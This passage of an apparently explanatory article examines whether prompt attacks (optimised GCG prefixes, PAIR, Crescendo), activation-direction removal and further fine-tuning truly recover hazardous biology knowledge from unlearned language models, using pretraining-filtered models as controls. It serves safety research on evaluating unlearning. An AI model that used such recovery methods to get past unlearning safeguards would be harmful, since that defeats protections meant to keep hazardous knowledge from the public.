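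A multiple-choice question might ask what kind of animal Harry Potter's pet Hedwig is, with the options toad, rat, cat and snowy owl. A prefix that mentions "Harry's snowy owl, Hedwig" leaks the answer. A prefix about how Harry worried whenever Hedwig was away on a long flight does not name the animal, but only the owl can fly. A model that had never seen the books could answer correctly after either prefix.

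The team added a check for leaks, where the model merely repeats a fact from the prompt. Nudges were harder to catch because the prefix doesn't contain the words of the answer. In one of their examples, the prefix describes how a process works and the question then asks for its name.

A hint can raise the score a lot without singling out one option. On a four-option question, ruling out one wrong option raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%, and ruling out two raises it to 50%. Prefixes that ruled out two wrong options on every question would therefore add 25 points to the score of a model that was otherwise guessing at random, about as much as the best optimised prefix added for RMU.

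PAIR is probably prone to hinting at the answer, because the attacker sees the question and succeeds when the target gets it right, and a hint is the easiest way to achieve that. Filler text and universal prefixes are much less likely to do this, because the same text goes before every question.

Crescendo, the gradual attack that the team kept, falls in between. Its first four turns come from a bank of prompts written for biology or cybersecurity as a whole, and the fifth is the test question. The prompts could explain some general ideas but are unlikely to hint at many individual answers. Any facts in the model's replies along the way must come from its weights or from the prompts.

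### Right letters without readable text

Łucki and colleagues also looked at what the RMU model writes after a prefix. They easily found prefixes that made it converse again, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that produced the highest multiple-choice scores did not always bring back readable text.

The researchers placed 24 prefixes before WMDP questions and had the RMU model write 50 tokens each time. They then used the original Zephyr to calculate the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts it. In the chat format, the RMU model's text had a perplexity of 70 without a prefix, which means that Zephyr gave each token a probability of about one in 70 on average.

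Among prefixes that gave less than 40% accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to produce text with lower perplexity. This no longer held above 40%. The most accurate prefixes did not produce the text with the lowest perplexity, and prefixes with equal perplexity differed widely in accuracy. Without the chat markers, perplexity levelled off once accuracy passed a certain point. Łucki and colleagues suggest that continuing a text is easier than replying as a helpful assistant, so fluent text without the markers may still be uninformative.

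The mismatch may arise because the model only has to rank four tokens once to choose a letter, but has to produce dozens in a row to write a reply. Each technical term it writes can set off RMU's noise again, so a prefix could suppress the noise long enough for the model to choose a letter but not to write an explanation.

Perplexity is only a rough guide to whether text makes sense. Without chat markers or a prefix, the RMU model's text had a perplexity of just 19.1, perhaps because repeated fragments are easy to predict. Łucki and colleagues don't report how many of the conversational replies were wrong. The original Zephyr gets about a third of the multiple-choice questions wrong, so some of its confident replies would be wrong too. Measuring how much worse the recovered model is would require comparing the two models' replies to the same questions.

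Their misspelled questions show more clearly how far answer letters and text can diverge. They had the original Zephyr continue the ordinary questions and measured the RMU model's perplexity on those continuations. It was about 2,373, roughly 1,600 times the original model's. With the misspellings that brought the RMU model's accuracy within 2.2 points of the original's, its perplexity fell to 30.7, still about 20 times the original model's value on ordinary questions. The RMU model was choosing the right letters almost as often as the original, but it remained much less likely to produce the original's text. Part of the remaining difference may come from the misspellings themselves, which would raise any model's perplexity on a clean continuation.

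Łucki and colleagues conclude that a coherent, compliant reply is weak evidence that an attack has succeeded. This casts doubt on tests that search replies for keywords or use another language model to judge them.

### Reading the replies behind the letters

In a small experiment, one researcher read the replies of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The unlearning methods were RMU, NPO, a variant of each (ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU), GradDiff and IDK-AP. The researcher recovered answers by removing directions from the models' activations or training the models further on school mathematics problems, not by changing the prompt.

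Removing a direction associated with the forget set raised the RMU version's biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. ILU-RMU went from 34.3% to 57.9%. The researcher then had both models write text for questions where the edit had changed the answer, and for questions that they had answered correctly all along:

| Model and answers | Text supports the answer | Text does not support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
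|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, recovered | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, right all along | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, recovered | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, right all along | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% and 47% of the recovered answers came with text that supported them, but the share was only 60% to 63% even for answers the models had never lost. A lack of supporting text is therefore not enough to show that a recovery was spurious. The RMU version contradicted itself or wrote incoherently equally often for recovered and never-lost answers, compared with about 7% of the time for the original model. This suggests that unlearning damage, rather than false recovery, caused much of the bad text.

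The 23% of RMU's recovered answers that the text did not support are more likely to have been lucky guesses. At an accuracy of 53.9%, blind guessing would account for nearly three in ten right answers, which is close to 23%. However, the percentages are all consistent with samples of 30 replies. At that sample size, the difference between 40% and 63% is slightly less than two standard errors and could be chance.

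Further training on the mathematics problems raised the RMU version to 69.5%. A smaller reading of the replies found a similar pattern, but this time the researcher knew which model had written each reply. The letter scores were most clearly misleading for NPO. Removing a direction raised its score from 26.6% to 56.4%, so it appeared to have recovered about as well as RMU, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the input.

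### A model that never learned the subject

A hint or a lucky multiple-choice guess should help a model that never learned the subject, but a prefix that only lifts suppression should not. Unlearning is also meant to make a model behave like one that never learned the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such models by removing texts on hazardous biology from the data before training. EleutherAI's accompanying blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, justifies this filtering in much the same way as Li and colleagues justified unlearning.

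The team had a language model list key terms from the WMDP biology forget set. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main training data. Their weak filter did the same for the main data, but in a final stage of training on selected texts it sent suspicious documents to a second classifier, which kept many of them. They trained each filtered model from scratch on 550 billion tokens and compared it with an unfiltered model of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

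They also made the test harder to pass by guessing. By their count, always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the public biology questions, so they dropped the questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. A second test has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. The team calculates the probability the model gives each answer on its own, adjusts it for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

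| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

After the team removed the most guessable questions, the strongly filtered model still scored 35.4% on multiple choice, about seven standard errors above chance. It may have used general biology, remaining clues in the options, or facts the filter missed. When the team scored each answer separately, the model performed at chance. A model that lacks the tested knowledge therefore doesn't necessarily score 25% on multiple choice.

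This matters for unlearned models, many of which score close to 25%. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which works like RR in the filler experiments, to their unfiltered model. The circuit-broken models scored slightly lower on multiple choice than the filtered ones, apparently because they failed to use clues or general knowledge that even a model without the forbidden facts could use. If a prompt raised such a model's score from 25% to 35%, it might have restored only the ability to use those clues and that general knowledge.

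### Prompt attacks on filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues ran a prefix test on these models but did not include RMU, ELM or NPO for comparison. They used a universal version of GCG to search for a prefix that led to correct answers on 32 questions kept out of the test. In a separate attack, they placed 16 solved questions before the test question. They ran each attack three times on the filtered models, the unfiltered model and two circuit-broken models, one of which had also undergone latent adversarial training.

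Under the optimised prefix, the filtered models revealed less on average than the circuit-broken ones. With the solved questions, they resisted better than the unfiltered model but worse than the circuit-broken ones. They resisted best when the team scored the answers separately, as one would expect of models that lack the facts.

This evidence is weaker than a direct test of the prefixes that worked on RMU. In the conference version of the study, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) report that each search ran for only 20 steps, while Dang and colleagues used 1,500. The team also didn't test the filtered models with Hindi filler or with a prefix found on an unlearned model. Their results support the view that a model without the knowledge resists prompts, but they don't show what score a Zephyr model without that knowledge would reach with the prefix from Łucki and colleagues.

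An attack on the models' activations raised their scores without clearly recovering knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues optimised small changes to the models' internal states on 32 held-out questions, then tested them on the rest. The filtered models' scores rose surprisingly far on multiple-choice questions, but not when each answer was scored separately. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. The filters may also have let through some knowledge that only the multiple-choice test was sensitive enough to detect.

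Training on false information often raised scores too. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set with errors and mixed the result into the final stage of training, expecting this to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further. The false biology is very unlikely to have taught the models the right answers. The team guesses that it made them more familiar with the vocabulary and so better at using clues in the questions.

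The control gives a much clearer result for further training on unrelated text. When the team trained the models on Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models did not improve. The articles didn't teach the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have had them already. This supports interpreting two earlier sets of results the same way, since Doshi and Stickland, as well as Łucki and colleagues, also recovered answers by training on general text, although they worked with other methods.

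Filtered models would also be good at detecting leaked hints. The team wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well when given the passage, but the circuit-broken ones often failed even with it. A PAIR prefix that contains a hint should therefore raise a filtered model's score, whereas an unlearned model might fail to use the hint, making it seem that the prefix contains none.

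*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* also placed passages from the forget set before the questions, and the same check would be useful there. That set includes papers that the WMDP team used to write the questions, so a passage could state the answer.

### Checks for a prompt test

A sound test would place the same prefix before the same questions for three models: the unlearned one, the original and one that never learned the subject. If their accuracies with the prefix are $U$, $O$ and $N$, the share of the original's subject knowledge that the unlearned model can use is

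$$\frac{U-N}{O-N}$$

Suppose a prefix changes the original model's score from 65% to 62% and the unlearned model's from 30% to 50%. The unlearned model has regained 20 of the 35 points that separated it from the original on plain questions, so the ordinary recovery share is 57%. The stricter share compares both models with the ignorant model, all using the prefix. If the ignorant model scores 41%, the unlearned model is 9 points above it and the original is 21 points above it, which gives 43%. Hints and test-taking tricks should affect all three models, so most of their effect cancels out in the stricter share.

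Each model should also write its answer before it sees the options, and people who don't know which model wrote a reply should judge whether it is right. Letter scores would still be useful because they can detect knowledge that a damaged model cannot express. Where the written answers and letter scores disagree, the original model's replies would show how much of the disagreement comes from unlearning and how much from the questions.

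General ability needs testing both with and without the prefix. If the MMLU score rises along with the biology score, the prefix may have restored the model's general ability rather than its access to biology knowledge in particular. If the MMLU score stays at chance throughout, as it did for one RMU version of Llama-3-8B, a flat biology score is not evidence that the biology knowledge was removed.

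The hardest part is finding a matching model that never learned the subject. None exists for Zephyr or Llama-3, but O'Brien and colleagues have published both filtered and unfiltered models, so someone could apply RMU or ELM to the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the control. The differences would be small, because the unfiltered model beats the strongly filtered one by only 7.6 points on multiple choice and 11.9 on separate answers. If a prefix restored half of that difference, the gain would be less than two standard errors on multiple choice and about three on separate answers.
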